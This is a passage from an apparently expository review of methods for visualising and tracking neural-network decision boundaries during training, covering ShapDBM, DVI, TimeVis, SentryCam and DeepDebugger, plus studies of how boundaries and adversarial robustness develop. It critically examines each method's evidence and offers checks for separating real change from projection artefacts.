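They tested the method on MNIST, SVHN (colour photographs of house-number digits) and CIFAR-4, which contains only the airplanes, cats, deer and ships of CIFAR-10. An early attempt with all ten CIFAR-10 classes had produced maps with less than 20% accuracy.

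| Data set | Classifier accuracy | Map accuracy, ordinary map | Map accuracy, ShapDBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The improvement on SVHN was very large. The ordinary map consisted of scattered tiny regions and showed the wrong colour for three out of four images, so its fragmentation was not evidence about the classifier. The Shapley map of the same classifier had a few large regions. But on the other two data sets, the ordinary map was 5 percentage points more accurate.

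Calculating the Shapley values is slow, taking about 5 hours for CIFAR-4, 16 for MNIST and 21 for SVHN. A subset of 10,000 SVHN images took about 3 hours and gave a map accuracy of 86.2%, so the full data set may not be necessary.

### Digits split by brightness

On the SVHN map, the digits 3 and 7 each had several separate regions. Watkin and colleagues inspected images from these regions and found that some regions contained bright digits on a dark background and others contained dark digits on a bright background. The digit 3 also had a third region, for grey images. In an ordinary plot of the dots, the threes appeared to form only two groups, because dots drawn later covered earlier ones.

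Watkin and colleagues then applied a Sobel filter, which keeps edges and removes overall brightness, to the images of 3 and 7 only, and trained a network on the result. They report an accuracy gain of 1.3%, compared with 0.65% in an earlier study by Rauber and colleagues that filtered all ten digits. Watkin and colleagues conclude that the map showed which classes needed treatment.

The brightness groups are a useful discovery, but the accuracy gain is weak evidence that they were a defect. The paper does not describe how the researchers treated the test images. If they filtered the threes and sevens there too, any picture reduced to edges had to be a 3 or a 7, and the network could have improved by using that clue without getting any better at reading digits. Nobody could apply such a filter in practice, because it requires knowing the digit in advance.

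Two simpler tests would settle the question. One is to measure the original network's accuracy separately on bright and dark threes and sevens. If the two accuracies are equal, the separate regions do no harm. The other is to train with randomly reversed brightness for these two digits and test on unaltered images, so that brightness gives no clue to a test image's class.

### Whether a tidier map is more faithful

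One purpose of a map is to show whether a classifier's regions are compact. A method chosen because it draws compact regions would hide real fragments along with false ones. Watkin and colleagues still count compact regions as an advantage. They argue that a simple network such as theirs should have compact regions with smooth boundaries, which would mean that a fragmented map is wrong.

Shapley values depend on the classifier's predictions, so some of the separation between classes is built into the layout, as in DeepView. Images that the classifier handles in the same way appear close together even if they look very different. This helps find groups such as the dark and bright threes, but clear gaps between clusters are not evidence of a wide margin between classes in input space.

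The synthetic images are another weakness. On SVHN, ShapDBM's reconstructions had better digit shapes than those of the ordinary map but duller colours, probably because pictures with different colours now lie close together on the map, and a network trained to minimise its average error returns something in between. On CIFAR-4, neither method's reconstructions resembled the original photographs. Watkin and colleagues argue that this is not a problem, because the map is meant to show the classifier's behaviour and inputs farther from the data reveal more of it. Each map pixel's colour does show the classifier's actual output for the synthetic image, but if that image is a blur, the output does little to predict what the classifier will do with a photograph.

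In CIFAR-4, for example, the airplanes form a large, clear cluster on the Shapley projection, but the map has no matching "airplane" region there and labels many of them as ships. Only 16% of the images that the classifier recognises as airplanes land on an "airplane" pixel, compared with 19% on the ordinary map. A reader of the Shapley map would wrongly conclude that the classifier confuses airplane images with ships, when it actually classifies their blurred reconstructions as ships.

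For SVHN, the map accuracy of 85.4% is better evidence for ShapDBM than the map's tidiness, because it measures how well the colours match the classifier's predictions for real images. It doesn't test the areas of the map that contain no real images. A stronger test would map a classifier whose fragments are known, such as one that copies the label of the nearest training example after researchers have changed a few labels at random. A faithful method should show islands around the changed examples, and those islands should disappear when the labels are corrected.

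## Tools that replay training

A slice or a map shows a classifier at one moment in training. Replay tools draw one at each of many checkpoints and play them in order, so a developer can see when a region formed or when an image crossed a boundary. The main difficulty is distinguishing changes in the classifier from changes in how the tool draws it.

### GINN and the two-input case

A network with only two inputs can be plotted without projection. In *GINN*, Darlow and Storkey (2018) trained one to reproduce a black-and-white picture of a bottle with a diamond in the middle. The inputs were a pixel's horizontal and vertical position, and the classes were black and white. The network had three hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each and trained for 1.28 million steps on random batches of 128 positions.

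GINN draws each unit's fold, the line where the unit's output switches on or off, and follows it through training. The fold of a first-layer unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b is the straight line w₁x + w₂y + b = 0. Changing b shifts the line without turning it, while changing one of the weights turns it. As in SplineCam's pictures, the folds of deeper layers and the decision boundary itself can bend only where they cross the folds of earlier layers.

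Darlow and Storkey saw the lines shift first and turn later. By the end, many folds had gathered at the corners of the bottle, and two units in the last hidden layer had almost the same fold. Another unit's fold kept jumping between two positions late in training while the loss stayed the same, so even an exact drawing may show changes that have no effect on the predictions.

Three runs reproduced the picture well. A fourth never learned the diamond, and the researchers could not identify why. Darlow (2018) adds in a post about the tool that the failed network drew the top of the bottle much better than a successful one did. All these observations come from looking at four runs on one picture.

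In a CIFAR-10 classifier, a first-layer fold is a surface with 3,071 dimensions, and a large network has many thousands of units. A tool could draw the same flat slice at every checkpoint, but most of the images lie outside the slice, so following thousands of images requires a projection.

### Matching one frame to the next

*NeuroMapper* (2022) points out that a projection computed from scratch at each checkpoint may rotate, flip or stretch the picture differently every time. If one frame is a mirror image of the last, almost every dot moves even though the classifier has barely changed.

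The usual remedy is to penalise movement. *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques* (2020) describes dynamic t-SNE, which is designed to preserve neighbours while limiting how far each dot moves between time steps. NeuroMapper does something similar with UMAP, fitting all epochs together and keeping each image close to its position in adjacent epochs. Such a penalty makes the animation smoother, but it suppresses real movement as well as spurious movement.

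### What DeepVisualInsight tries to preserve

*DeepVisualInsight* (DVI; Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) added decision regions to the moving dots. The tool colours each dot by its label and the background by the predicted class, with white for the boundary. A dot in the colour for "cat" on the background for "dog" is an image labelled cat that the classifier classifies as a dog.

DVI projects representations from a late layer instead of the images. For ResNet-18, each representation is a list of 512 numbers. The inverse projection turns a position on the page into a list of the same length, and the last part of the network computes logits from it.

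The researchers set four requirements for any tool of this kind:

- **Neighbours.** The nearest neighbours of an image's representation should also be its nearest neighbours on the page. The score is the share of the k nearest that remain, with k usually 15.
- **Boundary distance.** The boundary points nearest to an image's representation should also be the nearest on the page.
- **Reconstruction.** Projecting a representation onto the page and back should return nearly the same numbers.
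- **Continuity over time.** An image that keeps the same neighbours from one checkpoint to the next should stay in nearly the same place.

The second requirement is weaker than its name suggests, because its score depends on which boundary points are nearest, not how far away they are. A dot that keeps all 15 of its nearest boundary points gets a perfect score whether the boundary is at a distance of 1 or 10. The gap between a dot and the white band therefore doesn't measure the margin, even in representation space.

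### Finding boundary points by blending

DVI needs examples of boundary points before it can preserve their positions. Exact ties between the top two logits are hard to find, so DVI uses near ties. It rescales a point's logits so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and counts the point as part of the boundary if the top two then differ by at most 0.1.

Under this rule, the width of the white band depends partly on the score of the least likely class. Logits of 8, 7 and −2 become 1, 0.9 and 0, which qualifies. Logits of 8, 7 and 6 become 1, 0.5 and 0, which does not qualify, even though the top class has a lower probability (67%, compared with 73% in the first case).

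To find a boundary point, the program blends two images that the classifier assigns to different classes, giving one a weight of λ and the other 1 − λ. It adjusts λ by binary search until the blend is nearly tied between two classes. This takes about ten halvings if the images are 1,000 times as far apart as the band of near ties is wide. The program keeps λ at or below 0.4 so that one image dominates the blend.

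Ten classes form 45 pairs. The program favours pairs with few boundary points so far and, to a lesser extent, pairs for which the search usually succeeds. It collects one boundary point for every ten training images, or 5,000 for CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues chose blending over attacks such as DeepFool because it is faster and more likely to succeed within a fixed number of steps. But blending samples the boundary between photographs and can miss the parts, much closer to the photographs, that attacks find.

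### One autoencoder for each checkpoint

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and learns to rebuild it. DVI trains one for each checkpoint. The encoder reduces 512 numbers to two and serves as the projection, and the decoder turns two numbers back into 512 and serves as the inverse projection. Training minimises

L = L_UMAP + L_rec + 0.3 · L_time.

L_UMAP is the loss that UMAP uses. It pulls neighbours together on the page and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. To address the first two requirements, DVI applies this loss to pairs made up of two images, two boundary points, or one of each.

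L_rec is the average squared reconstruction error, with each coordinate weighted by 1 + g, where g is the sum of the absolute slopes of the top two logits with respect to that coordinate. After squaring and weighting, an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 in a coordinate that has no effect on these logits, and 0.04 in one where g is 3. The autoencoder therefore learns to be most accurate on the coordinates that decide the class.

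L_time connects the frames. Let W_t be the weights of the autoencoder at checkpoint t, and let s be the average share of nearest neighbours that images keep from the previous checkpoint. Then

L_time = s · ‖W_t − W_{t−1}‖².

Each autoencoder starts from the weights of its predecessor, and L_time penalises moving away from them. The penalty for a given change in the weights is three times as large when images keep 90% of their neighbours as when they keep 30%. The first checkpoint's autoencoder has no predecessor, so its loss omits L_time.

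### Tests and costs on ResNet-18

Yang and colleagues tested DVI on ResNet-18 classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, at the beginning, middle and end of training. t-SNE preserved more neighbours among the training images than DVI did, but it cannot place new images or colour the background. UMAP was about as good as DVI at preserving neighbours and predicted classes, but DVI was clearly better at keeping boundary points near the right images, even though both were trained on the same boundary points.

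The table gives the costs for one CIFAR-10 checkpoint. The comparison with DeepView uses 1,000 training images, because DeepView does not scale much further.

| Method | Data | Fitting the projection | Applying it to new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVI | Full data set | 793 s | 0.016 s |
| UMAP | Full data set | 50 s | 1,820 s |
| DVI | 1,000 images | 20 s | 0.004 s |
| DeepView | 1,000 images | 1,305 s | 563 s |

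The paper's text gives 16.8 seconds for UMAP's inverse projection, not 1,820, but DVI is far faster by either figure. DVI is slow to fit, though. At 793 seconds per checkpoint, fitting it to every epoch of a 200-epoch run takes 44 hours.

The continuity score is the correlation between the share of neighbours an image keeps and the distance its dot moves. A good tool should have a strongly negative score, because images that keep their neighbours should move little. These are the scores on test images:

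| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, starting from the previous weights | −0.448 | −0.578 | −0.613 |
| DVI without L_time | −0.460 | −0.466 | −0.286 |
| DVI | −0.498 | −0.611 | −0.632 |

L_time clearly helps DVI, but the full method improves on UMAP by only 0.02 to 0.05. A correlation of −0.5 accounts for just a quarter of the variation in how far the dots move. Some of the rest may be real change that a count of neighbours does not capture, and some is drawing error.

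### The flipped-label case

To show that DVI can help with debugging, the researchers changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a classifier for 200 epochs. The dots of correctly labelled images moved into the region of their class within the first few epochs. The dots of mislabelled images stayed in their original regions until late in training, then entered the region of their assigned class.

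In the conference version, Yang and colleagues describe this late move as if it applied to the mislabelled images in general, but in a longer version they say that only some of them moved. The accuracy figures support the longer version. Training accuracy rose from 60.42% at epoch 10 to 83.59% at epoch 100 and 88.44% at epoch 200. By then, the classifier's predictions still differed from 11.56% of the labels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. If it had learned all the wrong labels, it would have had to misclassify about 13% of the correctly labelled images, which is unlikely so late in training.

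The case shows that wrong labels can leave a visible trace, but not how well a developer could find them. The researchers chose representative dots for images whose labels they had changed themselves. They did not count how many mislabelled images an inspector would catch, or how many difficult but correctly labelled images also arrive late.

A ranking can also find mislabelled images, without a visualisation. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) scores each image at every epoch, positive if the prediction agrees with the label and negative if it does not, and adds up the scores over the whole run. Mislabelled images collect at the negative end of the ranking. Because predictions fluctuate during training, the sum is more reliable than the score from any one epoch. For the same reason, a single frame of an animation is weak evidence about an image.

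DVI's other main example follows adversarial training. Over three rounds, accuracy on adversarial examples rose from 51.3% to 68.8%, while test accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.9%. The animation follows one test image of a cat and its ten nearest adversarial examples, which belong to the class "dog". As training moved the adversarial examples into the dog region, the cat image moved there too. The accuracy figures show the trade-off, and the animation shows the developer a particular image that the new boundary misclassifies and the examples that may have caused the error.

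### False movement at epochs 97 to 100

Much of the same team soon found serious errors in DVI's animations. In *Temporality Spatialization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022), they examined epochs 97 to 100 of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. By then, the classifier's loss and accuracy were steady, and almost all training images kept their nearest neighbours in representation space.

The animation showed one dot moving back and forth, although neither its representation nor its neighbours had changed. Between epochs 99 and 100, a new "bird" region appeared in the middle of the picture, next to the "cat" region, but the bird images in it had come no closer to the cats in representation space. A developer watching these frames could have concluded that training was unstable or that the classifier had begun to confuse birds with cats.

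A short calculation separates the two causes of movement. Let x be an image's representation at one checkpoint and x′ its representation at the next, and let φ and φ′ be the two projections. The dot moves by

φ′(x′) − φ(x) = [φ′(x′) − φ′(x)] + [φ′(x) − φ(x)].

The first bracket is the effect of the new representation, and the second is the effect of the new projection. For example, if a representation is a single number that stays at 1 and the projection changes from 2x to 2x + 0.5, the dot moves from 2 to 2.5, entirely because of the second bracket. DVI retrains its autoencoder at every checkpoint, with some randomness, so the second bracket is rarely zero.

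The opposite error also occurs. The researchers found a dot that stayed still while its representation changed a great deal. They attribute this to L_time, which keeps the autoencoder's weights close to their old values when most images have not moved. This explanation is incomplete, because even an unchanged encoder moves a dot if the representation changes in a direction that affects the encoder's output. The dot stays still only if the change is in a direction that doesn't affect the old encoder's output, and L_time then makes the new encoder less likely to respond to that change.

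### TimeVis: one projection for the whole run

To fix this, the researchers built TimeVis, which trains a single autoencoder on the representations from all checkpoints. Because φ′ then equals φ, the second bracket is always zero. A dot therefore moves only when its representation changes, though the projection may still exaggerate or hide the change.

TimeVis first builds a network of links between representations. Some links join an image to its nearest neighbours at the same checkpoint. Others join an image's representation at one checkpoint to its most similar representations of the same image at other checkpoints. If an image's representation at epoch 80 returns to where it was at epoch 20, TimeVis can link the two directly. The autoencoder then learns to keep linked points close together in the plot.

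A run of 160 epochs on 50,000 images produces 8 million representations, too many to link in full. TimeVis therefore keeps a sample from each checkpoint. It draws a ball of fixed radius around every representation in the sample and adds more representations until the balls cover a chosen share of the data. If the balls covered all the data, a theorem would limit how much the sample could differ from the full data in features such as holes. TimeVis stops short of full coverage because outliers would otherwise have too much influence. The projection may therefore be least accurate for unusual images, which are often the ones a developer wants to inspect.

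The single autoencoder saves a great deal of time:

| Data set | Checkpoints | DVI | TimeVis | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 160 | 50,212 s | 4,035 s | 12 times |
| MNIST | 20 | 9,563 s | 551 s | 17 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 22,985 s | 1,381 s | 17 times |

The researchers summarise this as a 15-fold gain. For CIFAR-10, it reduces 14 hours to a little over one.

TimeVis was also better at preserving an image's path through the whole run, especially late in training. To measure this, the researchers ranked the distances between an image's positions at different checkpoints, both in representation space and in the two-dimensional plot, and compared the rankings. DVI was still better at keeping boundary points near the right images. On the older continuity score, which compares only consecutive checkpoints, TimeVis was slightly better on CIFAR-10 and MNIST but clearly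 worse on Fashion-MNIST, where it scored −0.164 on test images against DVI's −0.316 (lower is better).

On CIFAR-10 test images, DVI scored −0.498 in the first paper and −0.238 in the second, with the same network design. This change is larger than DVI's small gain over UMAP, so the gain is not a firm result.

### Pictures during training

TimeVis can start only after training ends, which is too late to stop a failing run. Saving everything for replay also takes a lot of storage. The 512-number representations of 50,000 images take up about 100 megabytes per epoch, or 20 gigabytes for 200 epochs. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' computing centre, CNIC (2025), lists storage, data transfer and the inability to intervene as the drawbacks of after-the-fact analysis, and has worked on analysis during training instead.

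*Neural Surveillance* (Yang and Dong, 2024) describes SentryCam, a successor to TimeVis that draws each checkpoint soon after it appears. SentryCam links the current representations to those from a few earlier epochs, each twice as far back as the one before. At epoch 100, for example, it uses epochs 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where an epoch took about 11 seconds, the average delay was 66 seconds with SentryCam, 85 minutes with TimeVis and 3.4 hours with DVI. On Food-101, a collection of larger photographs of 101 dishes, SentryCam kept up with training on average. Drawing a checkpoint took 235 seconds for a ResNet-50, whose epochs lasted 238 seconds, and 484 seconds for a vision transformer, whose epochs lasted 683 seconds.

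The same experiments show a weakness in the scores. For the ResNet-50 on Food-101, DVI beat SentryCam on the ranking of an image's positions over time, even though DVI's picture had collapsed into one long cluster. This is probably because the score compares each image only with itself at other epochs. If all the dots move along a line together, each image's positions can stay in the right order even when the classes overlap.

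Yang and Dong also misread one of their pictures. They trained a network to tell odd from even digits, adding new digits in five batches and keeping examples of old ones to prevent forgetting. They concluded from the blurred clusters that forgetting had affected the first batch most. But the network's accuracy on that batch was 94.3%, so it can have fallen by at most 5.7 percentage points. Accuracy was lowest on the third batch, at 82.8%.

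Several tools from 2025 and 2026 track aspects of training other than the decision boundary. *LatentFlow* (2026) plots how a network's representations of molecules change across layers and checkpoints. *NeuroViz* (2026) animates the signals and weight changes in small networks as they train. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses older statistical tools, such as hidden Markov models, to divide a training run into phases.

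### DeepDebugger and the evidence from users

An animation of 50,000 dots over 200 epochs contains 10 million positions, too many for anyone to watch. *DeepDebugger* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adds a program that recommends images whose dots move abnormally or whose predictions look suspicious. The developer marks each recommendation as useful or not, and the program uses this feedback to choose the next ones in about 0.015 seconds. In the researchers' tests, it found images of interest 5 to 10 times more accurately than simpler methods, and it still worked when up to 10% of the feedback was wrong.

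The program runs on top of tools such as DVI and TimeVis, so it can inherit their errors. A dot that jumps because the projection changed looks as abnormal as one that jumps because the classifier changed.

*DeepDebugger* also describes a study in which 16 people carried out two debugging tasks. According to the conference page, the recommendations saved 18.1% of the time or improved performance by 20.3%. The abstract in the published paper has "and" instead of "or". With "or", the sentence could mean that people were faster in one task and more successful in the other, while "and" suggests that they were faster and more successful at the same time.

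Sixteen people are too few to measure gains of this size precisely. Suppose two groups of eight did the same task, one with recommendations and one without, and completion times varied between people with a standard deviation of 30% of the average. The difference between the groups would have a standard error of 15 percentage points, so a measured saving of 18% would be compatible with anything from a 14% increase in time to a 50% saving. Having each person try both versions would narrow the range, but people also get faster with practice.

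A study this small can show that people are able to use the tool, and it can reveal very large effects. It can't establish that developers would find more defects in their own classifiers, where nobody has planted a problem. Comparing the tool with and without recommendations also doesn't test whether the animation itself is useful. That would require giving another group a plain list of images, ranked by how long the classifier's predictions differed from the images' labels.

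Other user studies leave the same gap. NeuroViz's developers compared it with six established tools and report that it improved perceived transparency without making the work more demanding, but a user can find a display transparent and still draw a wrong conclusion from it. LatentFlow's developers met twice a week for five months with the scientists who would use it, which is good evidence that the tool addresses problems those scientists have. In *VibE* (2025), a study of a tool for analysing errors in image models, one participant knew the two-dimensional picture distorted the data but still valued seeing how the samples were distributed. The participants also relied heavily on comparing predictions with correct labels and on viewing the images, neither of which depends on the accuracy of the projection.

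### Close on the page, far in input space

DVI, TimeVis and SentryCam all start from a network's internal representations. The tests of DVI and TimeVis used representations from a late layer, where the distance between two points does not indicate how far apart they are in input space.

Suppose two images both lie 10 units from the boundary in the late layer. If the earlier layers stretch distances toward the boundary 20-fold for the first image and 2-fold for the second, the boundary in input space is 0.5 away from the first image and 5 away from the second. The replay would still make the two images look equally safe. Paiton and colleagues measured boundaries directly in input space and concluded that they lie close to the images. A replay could therefore show an image deep inside the region for its correct class when a small change to the image would alter its classification.

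A dot's movement is ambiguous in the same way. The dot can approach the white band because the boundary has moved closer to the image in input space, or because the layers' representation has changed while the input-space boundary has not. During adversarial training, the boundary can move away from an image in input space without the image's dot moving.

The projection adds its own errors. In the charts that compare TimeVis with DVI, both tools preserve on average fewer than 6 of an image's 15 nearest neighbours. That is far better than chance, but most of the dots plotted closest to an image are not its nearest neighbours even in the late layer.

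### Telling real movement from a drawing error

A developer who sees a dot jump or a region appear in the replay can check the change against the saved checkpoints. The first two checks need only the classifier, and the others show what the drawing added.

1. **Compare the logits.** Run the image through the classifier at both checkpoints. If the predicted class and the gap between the top two logits have hardly changed, a dot that crosses the boundary on the page has not crossed it in the classifier.
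2. **Compare the neighbours in the full representation.** List the image's 15 nearest neighbours at each checkpoint, using all 512 numbers. A large jump with the same neighbours is probably a drawing error. The raw numbers alone are a poor test, because they can change without affecting any prediction.
3. **Look for movement of the whole picture.** If all the dots have turned, flipped or spread out together, line up the two frames before judging any one dot. *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (2026) mentions centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similar two sets of representations are, which can show without a picture whether the representation as a whole has changed.
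4. **Put the old representation through the new projection.** If the dot moves almost as far as it did in the animation, the projection caused the movement. This check applies to DVI, which has a new projection for each frame, and is unnecessary with TimeVis.
5. **Redraw the same checkpoints with different random numbers.** A movement or region that appears in only one of five drawings is not good evidence about the classifier.
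6. **Check what a new region contains.** Find the real images whose dots lie in it and see whether the classifier gives them that class. If the region is empty, measure how far its reconstructed representations are from any real one.
7. **Search for frozen dots.** Rank all the images by how many neighbours they have lost, including those whose dots have not moved. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) describes measures such as temporal stress, which compare how much each item changes in the original space with how far it moves on the page.
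8. **Measure robustness in input space.** Attack the image at both checkpoints with the same method and the same number of steps, and compare the smallest successful changes.

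## How boundaries form and change during training

A developer can also track a boundary through training by computing a metric at each checkpoint instead of plotting the boundary. Some of these metrics change while test accuracy stays the same. Researchers have used them to study the order in which a boundary takes shape, when it moves away from the data, and how training can suddenly distort it.

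### A straight boundary that bends later

Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, trained a small network on three clouds of points in a plane, with 80 points per class. At first the boundaries between the classes were almost straight. Between about epochs 150 and 250, they became smooth curves that fitted closely around each class. Accuracy on the 72 held-out points stayed near 100% throughout, because the clouds were far enough apart for either kind of boundary to pass between them. The curved boundaries weren't necessarily better, since the best possible boundary would consist of straight pieces if the three clouds had the same spread.

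To detect the change without looking at the boundary, the researchers measured how well each class covers a given point. Two points a distance d apart have a similarity of e^(−td), where t sets the scale. Each point x in a set X then gets a weight w(x), chosen so that the weighted similarities add up to exactly 1 at every point of X. The magnitude potential of any other point z is

ρ(z, X) = Σ w(x) · e^(−t·d(x, z)).

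Points in a dense cluster share their weight, so the cluster does not overwhelm an isolated point. The researchers divide the potential of z for its own class by its potential for the whole data set. Suppose z's class has one point at 0 on a line, the other class has one at 4, and t is 1. The ratio is 0.90 when z is at 1, 0.51 at 2, and 0.12 at 3.

Torkamani and colleagues computed this ratio from the network's logits. Its standard deviation across the validation points fell as the boundary bent and rose again after epoch 250, which they interpret as overfitting. But accuracy did not fall, and growing logits could also explain the rise. Doubling every logit affects the ratio exactly as doubling t would, without moving the boundary. Logits often keep growing in long training runs, so the ratio can change when the boundary does not. Rescaling the logits to a fixed average size at each checkpoint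 would test this explanation.

The ratio gave an early signal in a test of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on test data only much later. The task was addition modulo 37, which works like adding hours on a clock with 37 hours. The average ratio of the training points began to rise before validation accuracy did. However, the overall size of the network's weights began to fall slightly before the ratio began to rise, and measuring it takes almost no compute. The researchers also chose t mainly by trial and error, and a developer who wants a warning during a new run cannot do that in advance.

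The ratio also helps to find memorised images. Feldman and Zhang had earlier trained 4,000 networks on random parts of CIFAR-100 to measure how much each image's correct classification depends on its being in the training set. With the best value of t, the ratio from a single network had a correlation of −0.76 with these scores, compared with −0.66 for the gap between logits. The 500 most suspicious images by this ratio included 88 of the 500 most memorised ones. Simpler measures found at most 19, and random selection would give 5.

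### How a network learns a crossed boundary

In the XOR problem, the class depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so the correct boundary consists of the two coordinate axes. In *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, Braun and Imaizumi (2026) analysed how a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs learns XOR. In their main simulation, the network had 400 units and 600 inputs, of which 598 were irrelevant. The two relevant inputs followed a Gaussian distribution, so many points lay very close to the boundary.

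Early in training, the outputs are small and each unit develops almost independently. The part of its weights that points along one of the two diagonals grows by a constant factor at each step, while the rest stays about the same size. With the simulation's step size of 0.01, the theoretical factor is about 1.0025, so this part doubles roughly every 270 steps. The units end up in four groups, one for each diagonal direction. If the groups are equally strong, the output is approximately

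f(x, y) = (N/√2) · (|x − y| − |x + y|),

where N is the strength of each group. This is zero exactly when x or y is zero, whatever the value of N. Once the groups are balanced, the boundary is therefore in the right place, and further training only makes the output change more steeply across it. Balance matters because a group that is twice as strong as the others would shift part of the boundary from the horizontal axis to the line y = x/3. Braun and Imaizumi prove that the groups stay nearly balanced in the first phase, and their simulation shows the same.

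In this study, the boundary becomes sharper and the remaining errors lie very close to it. The study does not describe a straight boundary that bends later, as the experiment with three clouds does. In an additional test with a wavy boundary, the network learned only a straight approximation and then almost stopped improving, so a simple boundary early in training does not always develop into a more accurate one.

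### Which features hold the boundary in place

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues connected the boundary's position to features of the training data. They restricted DeepFool to chosen directions and measured how far an input has to move in those directions before its class changes. A long distance means the network is nearly insensitive to the features that vary in those directions.

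The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where the classes differed in one direction and the other 99 contained only noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 in the useful direction and 12.4 when the search was limited to the 99 noise directions. It was 102 in a three-dimensional subspace at right angles to the useful direction, but 28 in a random three-dimensional subspace, which nearly always includes a small component of the useful direction. Measurements in random directions can therefore hide which features a network uses.

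For images, the researchers used the discrete cosine transform, which splits a picture into wave patterns ranging from low frequencies (broad areas of light and dark) to high frequencies (fine detail). On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in low-frequency directions and far away in high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even. The researchers then swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the near and far directions largely swapped too, which is good evidence that the pattern comes from the data and not just the architecture.

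They also removed fine detail from the CIFAR-10 training images and trained an existing network on them for a few more epochs. Afterward, the network no longer had a nearby boundary in the high-frequency directions. Training on images without fine detail lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by only about 3%, so accuracy gave little indication of how much the boundary had changed. This is one of the few experiments in the paper that follow a boundary through continued training, since most of the others compare finished networks.

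In another artificial data set, a small change in the training data abruptly changed the boundary that networks learned. The two classes were separated by a narrow gap in one direction and formed alternating stripes, 10 units apart, in another. A network could use either pattern to tell them apart. The researchers trained separate networks on data with different gap sizes. When the size parameter was below 0.2, the networks followed the stripes, and above 0.5 they used a single straight boundary through the gap. Every network had 100% test accuracy, but robustness differed greatly. A boundary halfway between two stripes is 5 units from the data, while the straight boundary was only about 0.5 units away at the switch. The networks switched to the simpler boundary even though it was much easier to attack.

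Modifying a few training images also changed the boundary, mainly near those images. The researchers replaced 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with their closest adversarial examples, kept the original labels and continued training. For these 100 images, the boundary moved much farther away in the direction of the original attack. It changed far less around 1,000 unmodified images, and test accuracy remained at 90%.

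Full adversarial training had a wider effect. On CIFAR-10, the attacks changed mostly low frequencies, yet the distance to the boundary increased most in high-frequency directions. Testing robustness only in the directions of the training attacks would not detect this change.

### Robustness that arrives late

Ordinary training can also make a network more robust long after its accuracy has levelled off. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, call this delayed robustness. Throughout training, they attacked test images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and limits the total change to each pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to resist these attacks after about 10,000 training steps. After 200,000 steps, its accuracy under attack was almost as high as its ordinary test accuracy.

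The researchers explain this by the movement of linear regions, the parts of input space in which a ReLU network computes a single linear formula. They count how many units switch on or off near an image, a measure they call local complexity:

1. Choose 25 random perpendicular directions and take a step of 0.005 forwards and backwards from the image in each one, which gives 50 points.
2. Run these points through the network.
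3. Count the units that are on for some of the points and off for others.

In the network relu(x) + relu(y) − 1 from the description of SplineCam, the units switch at x = 0 and y = 0. If the steps follow the axes, the input (1, 0.004) has a local complexity of 1, because a step of 0.005 can make y negative but not x. At (1, 1), the local complexity is 0.

In experiments by Humayun and colleagues, local complexity usually fell at the start of training, rose until the network fitted its training data, and then fell again. The second fall began before the network became robust. SplineCam pictures of a network trained on MNIST show that late in training, many of the units' folds had gathered along the decision boundary, leaving large linear regions around the images. Humayun and colleagues call this "region migration".

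A network can have large linear regions and still not be robust, because the decision boundary can be close to an input even in a large region. If the nearest boundary point is in the same region as the input, the distance to it is exactly |F|/‖∇F‖, where F is the score difference. This distance is short when F is small or its slope is steep. Region migration is therefore consistent with the late gain in robustness but doesn't fully explain it.

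The PGD attacks could also have made the classifiers look more robust late in training than they were. PGD relies on gradients, and Burfitt and colleagues found that these can vanish after long training.

**Tests with stronger attacks.** Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) reduced this doubt in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* by using AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes a random search that doesn't use gradients. They found that local complexity fell as robustness rose in an MNIST network, a small language model trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million weights. The perturbation limits were small, at 0.03, 0.01 and 0.001. For the language models, the attacks changed the vectors that represent the text, not the words, so the results don't show that the models resist reworded prompts.

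Fahradyan and colleagues link region migration to massive activations, a few values in a representation that are far larger than the rest. The distance from a representation x to the fold of a unit with weights w and constant b is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. For example, with w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = 0, the point (1, −0.9) is 0.07 from the fold, and raising its first value to 100 increases the distance to 70. They prove that a large enough value moves the representation away from every fold in a layer if every unit gives that value enough weight. The proof leaves out attention and normalisation, although the language models use both.

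To test for a causal link, they set the largest values to zero and measured the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack. In the Shakespeare model, this share fell from 59% to 2%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen values left it at 57%. But removing the largest values also cut ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%. A damaged network may be easy to attack for many reasons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of region migration. A better test would shrink the largest values in steps and compare versions that keep their accuracy.

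In Pythia 1.4B, a larger model, local complexity fell relatively early in training and robustness rose with less delay. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that the much larger training set is the reason. This fits the 2024 experiments, in which networks trained on more data became robust sooner. Wider networks and networks trained with larger batches also became robust sooner, while training on random labels delayed robustness.

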